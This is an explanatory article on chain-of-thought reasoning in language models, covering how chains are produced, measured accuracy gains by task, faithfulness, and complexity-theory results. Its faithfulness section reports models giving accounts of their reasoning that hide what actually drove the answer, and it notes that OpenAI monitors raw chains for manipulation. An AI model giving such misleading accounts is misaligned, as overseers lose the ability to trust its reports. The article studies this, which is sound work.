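# Chain-of-thought reasoning in language models: why it improves answers, what it costs, and how reasoning learned by reinforcement compares with human-written reasoning

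## What a chain of thought is and how a model writes one

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has left, a model may note the starting number, subtract what the cooks used, add what they bought, and then state the total. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the practice in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, when users still needed a carefully built prompt to get a model to write such steps. Most leading models now write them unprompted. On some, including Claude Opus 5.5, developers cannot switch the behaviour off, according to the *Thinking* page of Anthropic's technical documentation.

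People value a chain of thought because it raises accuracy, above all in mathematics and logic, and because it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues called it "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though they added that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question. The text could improve accuracy even if it mostly fails to show how the model reached its answer.

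### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. How a text splits into tokens can matter. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) put spaces between the digits of their addition problems so that the model would receive each digit as a separate token.

To produce text, the network turns each token so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention lets a position use information from earlier positions. The top layer produces a vector at the last position, called the hidden state, from which the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run of the network, from tokens to probabilities, is called a forward pass. The software around the model then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities,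 adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The network's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout. The software usually stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to save time, but it could recompute them all from the text.

A chain of thought therefore needs no special machinery. Write x for the question, z₁ to zₙ for the tokens of the chain (z for all of them together) and a for the answer. The probability that the model writes this chain and then this answer is

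P(z, a | x) = P(z₁ | x) × P(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × P(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁) × P(a | x, z)

In the last factor, the chain is part of the input from which the model computes the answer. The formula allows the answer to depend on the chain but doesn't require it. A model could give the same answer whatever the chain contained.

A small puzzle illustrates the loop. Three cups stand in a row, with a ball under the left one. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right, then the left and right, then the left and middle again. Where is the ball?

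| Text the model reads | What it has to work out | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The ball starts on the left; swap 1 exchanges left and middle | After swap 1: middle |
| The question and line 1 | The ball is in the middle; swap 2 exchanges middle and right | After swap 2: right |
| The question and lines 1–2 | The ball is on the right; swap 3 exchanges left and right | After swap 3: left |
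| The question and lines 1–3 | The ball is on the left; swap 4 exchanges left and middle | After swap 4: middle |
| The question and lines 1–4 | The last position is the answer | Answer: middle |

Each line takes several forward passes, one per token. The key pass produces the position word. It has to combine the position on the previous line with the next swap in the question, both of which are already in the text. A model that answers at once has to work through all four swaps within the layers of a single pass. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the "iteration heads" that Cabannes and colleagues identified, which are attention components that focus on the model's own earlier tokens and carry the interim result into the next step. Mistakes carry forward in the same way, so if the model wrongly writes "left" after swap 2, the third line starts from the left.

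### What training contributes

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on example responses written by people or other models. It adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to reproduce those responses, token by token.

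In reinforcement learning, the model learns from responses it writes itself rather than from text it is given to copy. A scoring procedure gives each response a reward, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right (an outcome reward), the steps before the answer can take any form that tends to lead to right answers.

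Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. For reasoning, this often means supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought that a stronger model wrote.

### Four ways to get a chain of thought

Researchers had trained models on written-out solutions since at least 2017. Nye and colleagues called the space for such steps a "scratchpad" and trained models to fill it with the working of an algorithm. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad in the training text shows that 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1, and then that 2 + 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8, carry 0. The answer, 86, comes after the scratchpad closes. They fine-tuned models on 100,000 sums of this kind. For computer programs, the scratchpad listed each line of code as it ran and the value of every variable afterwards, which is the same kind of task as the cups puzzle. Nye and colleagues pointed out the drawback that somebody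 has to work out in advance what the steps for each kind of task look like.

(The vocabulary varies. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a scratchpad as a managed workspace and a chain of thought as a mere sequence. The difference is thin, since in both cases earlier tokens stay in the text and later ones can draw on them. It is simpler to call the space a scratchpad and the text in it a chain of thought.)

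Wei and colleagues got models to write out steps without changing their weights. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, some steps in plain English and an answer, and the model followed the same pattern for a new question. Three of the researchers independently wrote steps for the same examples, and all three versions beat examples without steps, so no particular style was essential. Only models of roughly 100 billion parameters (weights) benefited from this prompting, while smaller ones produced fluent but illogical chains. Small models can still learn to use steps through training, as Nye and colleagues had already shown by teaching models of a billion parameters or fewer to add with a scratchpad.

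*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model can write out its steps without examples if "Let's think step by step" is added after the question. The procedure makes the feedback loop visible because it runs the model twice. The first run produces the steps. The second run completes a new prompt containing the question, the steps and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". On a puzzle about tracking three shuffled objects, much like the cups, the added sentence raised accuracy from 31.3%, about what guessing would achieve, to 52.4%.

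Reasoning models write a long chain of thought without being asked, because they have been trained to. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one failed. The announcement did not describe the reward or what examples of reasoning the model had seen before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek disclosed far more about its R1 model the following year. Chains of thought have also grown longer, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response. Developers can set how much effort the model spends.

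These methods differ greatly in how much people specify the steps. Nye and colleagues prescribed every line. Wei and colleagues supplied eight examples, and Kojima and colleagues supplied one sentence, though in both cases the model had already learned from human writing what step-by-step work looks like. With an outcome reward, nobody has to specify the steps.

### Three things easily taken for a chain of thought

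An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have helped to produce it, because the model writes from left to right and the answer is already part of the input when the explanation begins. When Wei and colleagues had the model give its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning.

Such explanations can also be wrong about the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features looked up the approximate sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while others did the calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues list this among failures of chain of thought, but the model gave its account after answering, so the case is weaker evidence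 about the steps a model writes before it answers.

Users of commercial products usually see only a summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI hid o1's raw chain and showed a model-written summary instead, citing user experience and competitive advantage. It also wanted to monitor the chain for signs of problems such as manipulation. It believed this required not training the chain to follow company policy, and it did not want to show users a chain without that training. OpenAI still withholds the raw tokens and offers an optional summary, and Google offers "thought summaries" for its Gemini models. Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary and has no setting that returns the original. On its newer models, developers must request even the summary. Readers usually cannot compare a summary with the original. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, are an exception,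 and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass the raw text along.

Models also reason without writing anything. When asked where a novel's author was born, a model can identify the author in its early layers and use the name in later ones, all within one forward pass. Pan and colleagues call this implicit reasoning and report that the number of layers limits how many steps it can take. Latent reasoning models extend this idea. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model reduces its hidden state to one token, writes the token out and reads it back in. Coconut, a latent design, feeds the hidden state itself back as the next input and puts only the answer into words. Training still uses human-readable text. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) explains that Coconut gradually replaces segments of written chains with vectors, and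 that a related design, CODI, compresses written reasoning into vectors.

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, put the storage size of a token at about 15 bits and that of a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at about 41,000 bits, though a model may use little of the extra capacity. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes the hope that a vector can hold several candidate next steps at once because it need not settle on one word. Nye and colleagues had seen an advantage in making the model commit to a definite token at each step, which gives small errors less chance to build up. Another advantage of tokens is that people can read them.

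### Validity, causal dependence and faithfulness

People who call a chain of thought good may mean any of three things. A chain of thought is valid if its steps are correct and lead to the answer. The answer causally depends on the chain if changing or removing steps changes the answer. The chain is faithful if its steps describe what actually produced the answer.

Suppose three models get the cups puzzle, and two of the prompts also contain a remark from a friend of the user. The correct answer is still "middle".

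| Model | Friend's remark | Positions the model writes | Answer | Valid? | Answer depends on the steps? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I think it's the middle" | middle, right, left, middle | middle | Yes | No | No |
| B | None | middle, right, right, right | right | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | "I think it's the left" | middle, right, left, left | left | No | Yes | No |

Model A tracks the ball correctly in its written steps but takes its answer from the friend, so it still answers "middle" when an experimenter scrambles the written positions. Model B fails to move the ball at swap 3, and this error, which appears in its text, causes its wrong answer. Model C changes its last line to match the friend's remark, then copies its answer from that line. If an experimenter changes the line to "middle", the answer changes too, but the friend does not appear anywhere in the text.

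A correct answer doesn't show that the written steps are correct. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that ended in correct answers and found that two had reached them by coincidence. Barez and colleagues describe "silent error correction", in which a model makes an error in a written step and then continues with the correct value without comment. For example, it might write 16 for the side of a triangle that should be 13, then use 13 in the next step. Following the written steps literally would give a different result.

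A convincing chain of thought may still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's computation, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it labeled 217 as basing a method or a safety claim on the text being a true account of the model's computation. An automatic classifier that reads excerpts will make some mistakes, but the assumption would still be common even if many of those labels were wrong.

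Writers define faithfulness differently. Barez and colleagues require causal dependence and three further conditions: each step must make a difference (causal relevance), the text must leave out no important cause (completeness), and the reasoning must meet normal standards of correctness (soundness). They call the four jointly necessary, but concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately, as model B does. Treating validity as separate from faithfulness avoids this problem. If causal dependence is also treated separately, a model can work out the answer inside its layers and still write a faithful account that it did not need.

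These properties also need different tests. A reader can test validity just by checking the steps. Testing causal dependence requires an experiment on the text, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Cutting the chain short or deleting steps shows whether the model needs its chain, while inserting an error shows whether a wrong chain constrains what the model writes next. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) calls a chain "decorative" if the model's answer does not depend on it. Logical support between steps does not establish causal dependence, since a model may rely heavily on a line that proves nothing and make no use of one that does. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) therefore measures the two separately. Faithfulness is harder to test because the tester needs evidence about the computation from a source other than the chain. Changing the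 prompt sometimes provides it. If removing the friend's remark changes model C's answer from "left" to "middle", the remark influenced the answer even though the chain never mentioned it. Where the hidden cause is a shortcut inside the network, as in the sum of 36 and 59, the tester has to examine the network's internal computation.

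## How much written reasoning improves answers, and on which tasks

The simplest way to measure how much a chain of thought helps is to ask one model the same questions twice, once with room to write steps and once without. The gain is the difference between the two scores, in percentage points. It ranges from more than 60 points on competition mathematics to about zero on many questions of fact and common sense, and it is negative on a few kinds of task.

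### The early results

Nye and colleagues compared direct answers with scratchpad answers in 2021, using polynomials of degree three or less. The model had to evaluate the polynomial at a given whole number, and the scratchpad held the value of each term before the total. A model with 137 billion parameters, shown four solved examples in its prompt, got 8.8% right when it answered directly and 20.1% with the scratchpad. A model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the task, got 31.8% right without the scratchpad and 50.7% with it. The difference was greater on addition problems. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on sums of nine and ten digits, while models with one did better the larger they were.

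Two of their results on computer programs were less clear-cut. With a few examples in the prompt, writing out each line of a short artificial program as it ran raised accuracy from 11% to 26.5%, but only after the researchers relaxed the scoring. The model kept giving its result under the wrong variable name, and its score under the original rule would have been near zero. Written steps can also lower accuracy when a model hasn't yet learned to write useful ones. After fine-tuning on just 374 programming tasks written by people, the model scored 10% when answering directly and 5% with a scratchpad. Adding programs that the model had written itself to the training data then improved the scratchpad version significantly and made direct answering worse.

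Wei and colleagues tested problems in ordinary language, mainly from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take roughly two to eight steps. Prompts with eight examples that included written steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models, compared with the same examples without steps. PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, beat the previous best result, which came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for the task and paired with a second model that checked its solutions. The gain was very small or negative on problems that need a single operation, and models too small to write coherent chains did worse with steps than without. Even a large model often failed. Of 50 chains with wrong answers from a 137-billion-parameter model, just under half were almost right, with an arithmetic slip or one missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

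### Mathematics and logic against everything else

Written reasoning has helped mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic, though these results led many people to expect it to help with any question that takes thought. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched the 4,642 papers of three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve, such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

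They then ran their own tests on 20 datasets and 14 models and got the same result. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. On common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension, scores were about the same with both kinds of prompt.

The same pattern appears within MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response, and the group with the sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from written reasoning. This is a crude way to find mathematics. Because the rule also checks the response, it selects questions on which the model calculated, and it can't be applied until the model has answered. But such a lopsided split would be hard to explain if written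 reasoning helped equally with law and history.

Outside mathematics and logic, the gains were sparse. Of 182 pairings of a model with a dataset on knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning, 59 showed a statistically significant gain, and 26 of those came from MMLU and its harder successor, where mathematics questions account for most of the effect. Ten of the 14 models gained on StrategyQA, a set of questions designed to be broken into parts, and six gained on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries. There was no overall gain on MuSiQue, even though its questions also require chaining several facts together, so having several steps is not enough for a question to benefit from written reasoning.

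Sprague and colleagues suggest that a problem's steps must be laborious to carry out for chain of thought to help. They tested this by separating planning from execution. The model first turned a problem into a short program or a set of logical formulas. It then either answered directly from that plan, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to a Python interpreter or an automated theorem prover. Most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing, and little came from having the plan. The external tool did better than both other methods in most settings. Chain of thought therefore helps most on problems that such tools can often solve better, if the model can use them.

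Sprague and colleagues gave direct answering less computation than chain of thought, and they concede that a fair comparison would give both the same amount, for instance by combining direct answers to several prompts. They also left out long-horizon planning almost entirely. Pan and colleagues describe a study of planning by Stechly and colleagues that used Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks into a target arrangement. Chain-of-thought prompts helped only when the worked examples closely resembled the test problems, and the gain faded quickly as the problems grew more complex than the examples.

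### Sorting questions by how many steps depend on earlier ones

If laborious execution is what matters, the gain should grow with the number of serial steps, where each step needs the result of the one before. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this with three fairly small models and five benchmarks. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens when reasoning, but on most benchmarks they could write at most 32 when answering directly, too few to work anything out. Kurtulush used 800 questions from each benchmark except HumanEval, which has 164.

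| Benchmark | What it asks for | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
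| ARC-Challenge | Hard science questions | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from direct answer to chain of thought.*

Scores rose by 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics benchmarks and by 0 to 4.6 points on the two knowledge benchmarks. The model with 8 billion parameters gained 60 points on GSM8K, so the size threshold of 2022 no longer holds. Later training has taught small models to write usable steps.

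Better evidence comes from comparing problems within each benchmark, where the subject stays the same and only the number of steps changes. Kurtulush grouped the MATH problems by a count of equations. When the largest model answered directly, its accuracy fell from 45.5% on the group with the fewest equations to 15.4% on the group with the most. With a chain of thought, it stayed between 82% and 89% in every group. The same pattern appeared on GSM8K, where direct accuracy fell from 54.2% to 7.1%, although the group with the most equations held only 14 problems. Chain of thought still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 points on all three models when the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems were changed, which makes it unlikely that the models were reciting memorised solutions.

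Kurtulush had also predicted, before the main analysis, that written reasoning would lower scores on the knowledge benchmarks by adding noise. It didn't.

The study has considerable weaknesses. Its token limits remove both the space to write down interim results and the extra computation that comes with writing, so the design cannot separate their effects, as the paper acknowledges. The knowledge benchmarks were probably in the training data, and direct scores of up to 95% leave little room for improvement. The classification of benchmarks by the kind of computation they need is also questionable, because a separate model's classifications of individual questions matched it on only 1.5% of ARC questions and 4.3% of HumanEval problems.

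The HumanEval figures look even less reliable. The largest model scored 62.2% overall with direct answers, but no group in the breakdown by depth scored above 28.6%, and those groups contain 163 of the 164 problems, so the two figures cannot both be right. The larger Qwen model also scored below the smaller one when answering directly, which is odd within one model family. Kurtulush has already corrected scoring errors in an earlier version of the paper. It seems wise to set the code results aside, including the 28.7-point drop for the smallest model, until someone replicates them.

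### One model with reasoning off and on

Most models in these studies answered directly or in steps depending on the prompt. *Exstill* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models instead accept effort settings from none to the maximum. These settings allow a cleaner test because only the reasoning changes, while the weights and questions stay the same.

DeepSeek published such figures for its V4 models, which have a non-thinking mode and two thinking modes, high and maximum. The rows for the two mathematics competitions come from a copy of DeepSeek's results on a page titled *deepseek v4*.

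| Benchmark for V4-Pro | Off | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 35.3 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
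| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

The gains rank roughly as expected from the 2024 results, with mathematics at the top and knowledge at the bottom, but some are much larger. At maximum effort, programming gained 37 points and graduate-level science gained 17. Except on short factual questions, nearly all of the benefit came from turning reasoning on at all. On those questions, high effort added about one point and maximum effort added almost 13, which does not fit the idea that written reasoning helps only with calculation. A very long chain may give the model more chances to recall a half-remembered fact and check it against others, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

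These are the developer's own figures, and turning thinking off does more than remove the chain of thought, because the modes were trained differently. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate specialist models for the different modes, with different penalties on length, and then distilled its specialists into one model. The non-thinking mode was therefore trained to answer briefly, which could make the gap larger than the reasoning itself would. It can also write some working in its visible answer, which would make the gap smaller. Without thinking, the smaller V4-Flash got 40.8% on the HMMT problems, nine points above V4-Pro, while the two were nearly level at maximum effort, which suggests that the scores without thinking reflect more than ability.

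Average accuracy can understate how much reasoning helps on hard problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at low and high effort on 160 problems that ask for the best explanation of some observations. Overall accuracy rose only from 82.5% at low effort to 86.3% at high effort. On the third of the problems that people found hardest, it rose from 53.8% to 69.2%, while high effort gave no advantage on the easiest third. The hardest third contains only 52 problems, so the rise there amounts to eight more correct answers. Still, it fits Wei and colleagues' finding that the model gained little on one-step arithmetic because it could already do the problems.

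### Why comparing two different models can mislead

Many developers release "thinking" and "instruct" versions of a model, and researchers often treat the difference in their scores as the value of reasoning. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026), for example, found that thinking versions consistently beat instruct versions on recall and on tracking a changing state, often by large margins. The written steps are a plausible cause, especially for tracking, but the two versions were also trained differently, and the thinking version may owe part of its lead to more practice on similar problems. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared five pairs of models matched for family and size, which removes some differences but not the difference in training. It found that thinking models did better on tasks that need extended reasoning but not on pattern matching.

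The benefit of written reasoning could also be understated. *Exstill* cites a finding by Qian and colleagues that models trained to reason on general tasks get worse at financial problems. A low score on those problems might therefore come from the training rather than from the chain of thought.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) comes closer to a fair test. It compares two copies of one 8-billion-parameter base model after training with the same reinforcement-learning method, one copy writing its thoughts before each response and the other responding immediately. The copy that thought first did clearly better and also beat an instruct model with 70 billion parameters. When the researchers told the larger model, which had not been trained to think first, to plan its response in a separate thinking section, its scores went down.

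### Why "think step by step" now adds little

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to prompts, which helped models that would otherwise have answered at once. By 2024, Sprague and colleagues noted, systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps by default on reasoning problems. To get direct answers for comparison, the researchers had to use instructions such as "immediately generate the answer". Reasoning models also work through steps without being told to, so adding Kojima's sentence is redundant.

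Testing the sentence on a reasoning model therefore measures only the sentence's effect. Even if the score stays the same, the chain of thought may still be adding 60 points, because the model wrote one in both conditions.

Asking for written reasoning also affects models that weren't trained by reinforcement learning to think, but less than that training does. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) tested whether models judge syllogisms by the standards of modern logic. Adding the request to instruct models' prompts moved them part of the way toward those standards, while models trained by reinforcement learning to think shifted more fully.

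Some evidence suggests that the extra instruction can also do harm. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, reports a finding that chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered the performance of reasoning models on a range of tasks from cognitive psychology, with a smaller drop for other models. The guide gives no figures, so this is weak evidence. It recommends telling models to "think hard", because recent ones control how long they reason and sometimes stop too early. Unlike a chain-of-thought prompt, this asks for more reasoning from a model that would have done some anyway, much as an effort setting does. The guide bases this advice mainly on experience with a counting problem.

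### Tasks on which written reasoning lowers accuracy

If a model already answers 95% of questions correctly without writing anything, a chain of thought can raise its accuracy by at most five points, but mistakes in the written steps could lower it by up to 95. Losses should therefore be most common where direct answers are already good, and several of the reported cases fit this pattern. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench, that includes 72 domains where thinking helps little or not at all. These domains contain mostly simple factual and general-knowledge questions, and unnecessary reasoning sometimes makes the answers worse.

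Written reasoning can also fail to help, or even hurt, on tasks about single characters. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B with thinking on and off. The Qwen model did better without thinking when it had one example to follow, and thinking hurt it on a palindrome test. The Gemma model scored essentially the same in both modes on the character tasks it had nearly mastered. The paper interprets these results as a sign that a chain of thought makes the surface form of the output more variable, which distorts the result when the model already knows the answer. If so, part of the loss may come from how the model presents its answer rather than from the answer itself.

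Written reasoning seems to fail on some tasks for a different reason. Pan and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues tested models on psychology tasks that people do worse on when they stop to think, such as certain trick riddles and intuitive judgments. Chain-of-thought prompts substantially lowered the models' accuracy too. Pan and colleagues suggest that writing out steps leads the model to overcomplicate a problem that a quick response would have solved. Models and people may share a weakness here, but they could also fail on the same riddle for unrelated reasons.

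Reasoning before acting can improve a model's planning but make its precise actions less successful. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 control agents in simulated environments and asked them to think before choosing each action. Their perception and planning scores rose, most of all on tasks that needed planning far ahead. Their success at precise actions, such as aligning with an object or navigating, fell significantly. The paper suggests that excessive reasoning may interfere with simple movements, but it did not test this explanation.

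## Why written steps let a model compute more

Written reasoning helps most on problems where many steps depend on earlier ones. The most developed explanation is that a model can do only a limited amount of serial computation in one forward pass, and each token it writes gives it another pass, which can start from an earlier result.

A language model runs a fixed number of layers in each forward pass. A longer question gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it adds no layers. With realistic numerical precision, a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, and some problems that are easy to solve step by step are probably outside that class. When a model writes down a result and reads it back, it runs all its layers again on that result, so a chain of thought that grows with the problem allows computations that a single pass probably cannot do.

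### What a shallow circuit can do

Computer scientists model parallel computation as circuits of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the number of rounds it needs if all the gates in a round work at once. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve it with a depth that stays constant as the input grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. These circuits finish in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input.

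TC⁰ includes counting, sorting, multiplication and division. Circuits without majority gates form a weaker class, AC⁰, which provably cannot solve parity, the problem of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. In a third class, NC¹, each gate reads only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC¹ contains all of TC⁰, and most researchers believe it contains more, but nobody has proved it.

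Language models are built on transformers, which are networks with layers of attention. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on their earlier proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers immediately. The proof assumes "log precision", meaning that the bits in each stored number grow with the logarithm of the input length, just enough to store a position or a count. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), finds that essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought are consistent with this limit.

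### Five objects instead of three cups

The three-cup puzzle is an example of composing permutations, or rearrangements. Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and each rule lists the old positions of the objects in their new order. The rule 2 3 1 4 5 changes A B C D E to B C A D E. A model can write out the row after each rule in its chain of thought.

| Rule | Row after the rule |
|---|---|
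| Start | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 1 2 4 5 3 | B C D E A |
| 3 1 2 4 5 | D B C E A |
| 2 1 4 3 5 | B D E C A |

Writing each line requires only the previous line and one rule, so the work per line stays the same however many rules there are. A small network can therefore apply a thousand rules by writing one line for each.

A model that answers immediately has to combine the rules inside its layers. The quickest general method is to merge them in pairs. The first two rules combine into 2 3 4 5 1, the last two into 1 3 4 2 5, and merging those results gives 2 4 5 3 1, which again turns A B C D E into B D E C A. Four rules take two rounds of merging, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly as rules are added, but the model's number of layers is fixed.

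Some versions of the puzzle have a way around this. With two cups, only the number of swaps matters, and a shallow circuit can count them all at once. More elaborate methods of the same kind work for three or four cups, so the original puzzle is in TC⁰ even with a million swaps. Nobody knows such a method for five cups. Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a shallow circuit for it would show that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class.

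Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on this task in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). One group of models learned to write the running results as a chain. To control for the extra information in the chain, another group received the same results as training labels at each position but could not write anything before answering. Only the models with a chain solved the task well. Accuracy without one was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five.

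### The theorems

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving sets of linear equations, both modulo a fixed prime to avoid decimals. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is a problem size at which no log-precision transformer within those limits can answer every case directly. When the model writes its steps in ordinary mathematical notation, five layers of constant width are enough to evaluate expressions up to any given length, one operation at a time. Four layers are enough to solve the equations by eliminating one variable at a time.

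They proved a similar result for dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by filling in a table of smaller ones. The result holds if the table doesn't grow too fast, each entry depends on a fixed number of earlier entries and inputs, and a small network can approximate each operation. Many textbook algorithms meet these conditions, including the one that finds the fewest edits needed to turn one string into another.

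Merrill and Sabharwal asked how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering.

| Tokens written, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | At most what a computer can solve with memory in proportion to log n |
| In proportion to n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the five-object puzzle, and at most what memory in proportion to n allows |
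| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input once, from left to right, with a fixed amount of memory. Merrill and Sabharwal establish these powers by showing that a transformer can imitate one step of a general-purpose computer with each token it writes. Their construction assumes a somewhat idealised network in which attention averages evenly over the positions it selects, each position attends only to earlier ones and not to itself, and the network can normalise a chosen part of its vector rather than all of it. The upper limits in the table hold without these assumptions.

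Li and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why very short chains add little. A chain of log n tokens, each either 0 or 1, has only about n possible versions, so a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one consistent with what the model would write. For longer chains, the number of versions grows too fast for this. Li and colleagues' main theorem covers much cruder arithmetic, in which each number has a constant number of bits. If a circuit with T gates can solve a problem, and T grows no faster than a power of n, then a transformer with a constant number of layers can solve it with a chain whose length is proportional to T. The transformer's vectors need to grow only with log n. The model writes the output of one gate per token, and each output starts again at the first layer when it goes back in as input. The theorem allows a different network for each input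 length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's requires one network for all lengths.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that the gain from more steps never levels off. Raising the limit on a chain's length from r(n) steps to r(n)^(1+ε) always makes new problems solvable, however small ε is, as long as r(n) is at least n and reasonably well-behaved. For example, some problems can be solved in n^1.01 steps but not in n. The proof builds on the theorem that computers can solve more problems with more time, and it doesn't assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

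### How far the theorems reach

Most of the statements about what a single pass cannot do rest on that unproved difference. If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, a single pass might handle the five-object puzzle after all. The exception is constant precision. Li and colleagues proved that a single pass is then limited to AC⁰, which cannot solve parity, while a chain of n steps can. (When Pan and colleagues give parity as an example of a problem that a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve, this is true only at constant precision.)

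The proofs of the TC⁰ limit assume that the network adds up a long list of numbers exactly and rounds once at the end, but real hardware rounds after every addition. Li and colleagues showed that the limit still holds with rounding after every addition, at log precision, for numbers without an exponent. They left the question open for ordinary floating-point numbers, which have one.

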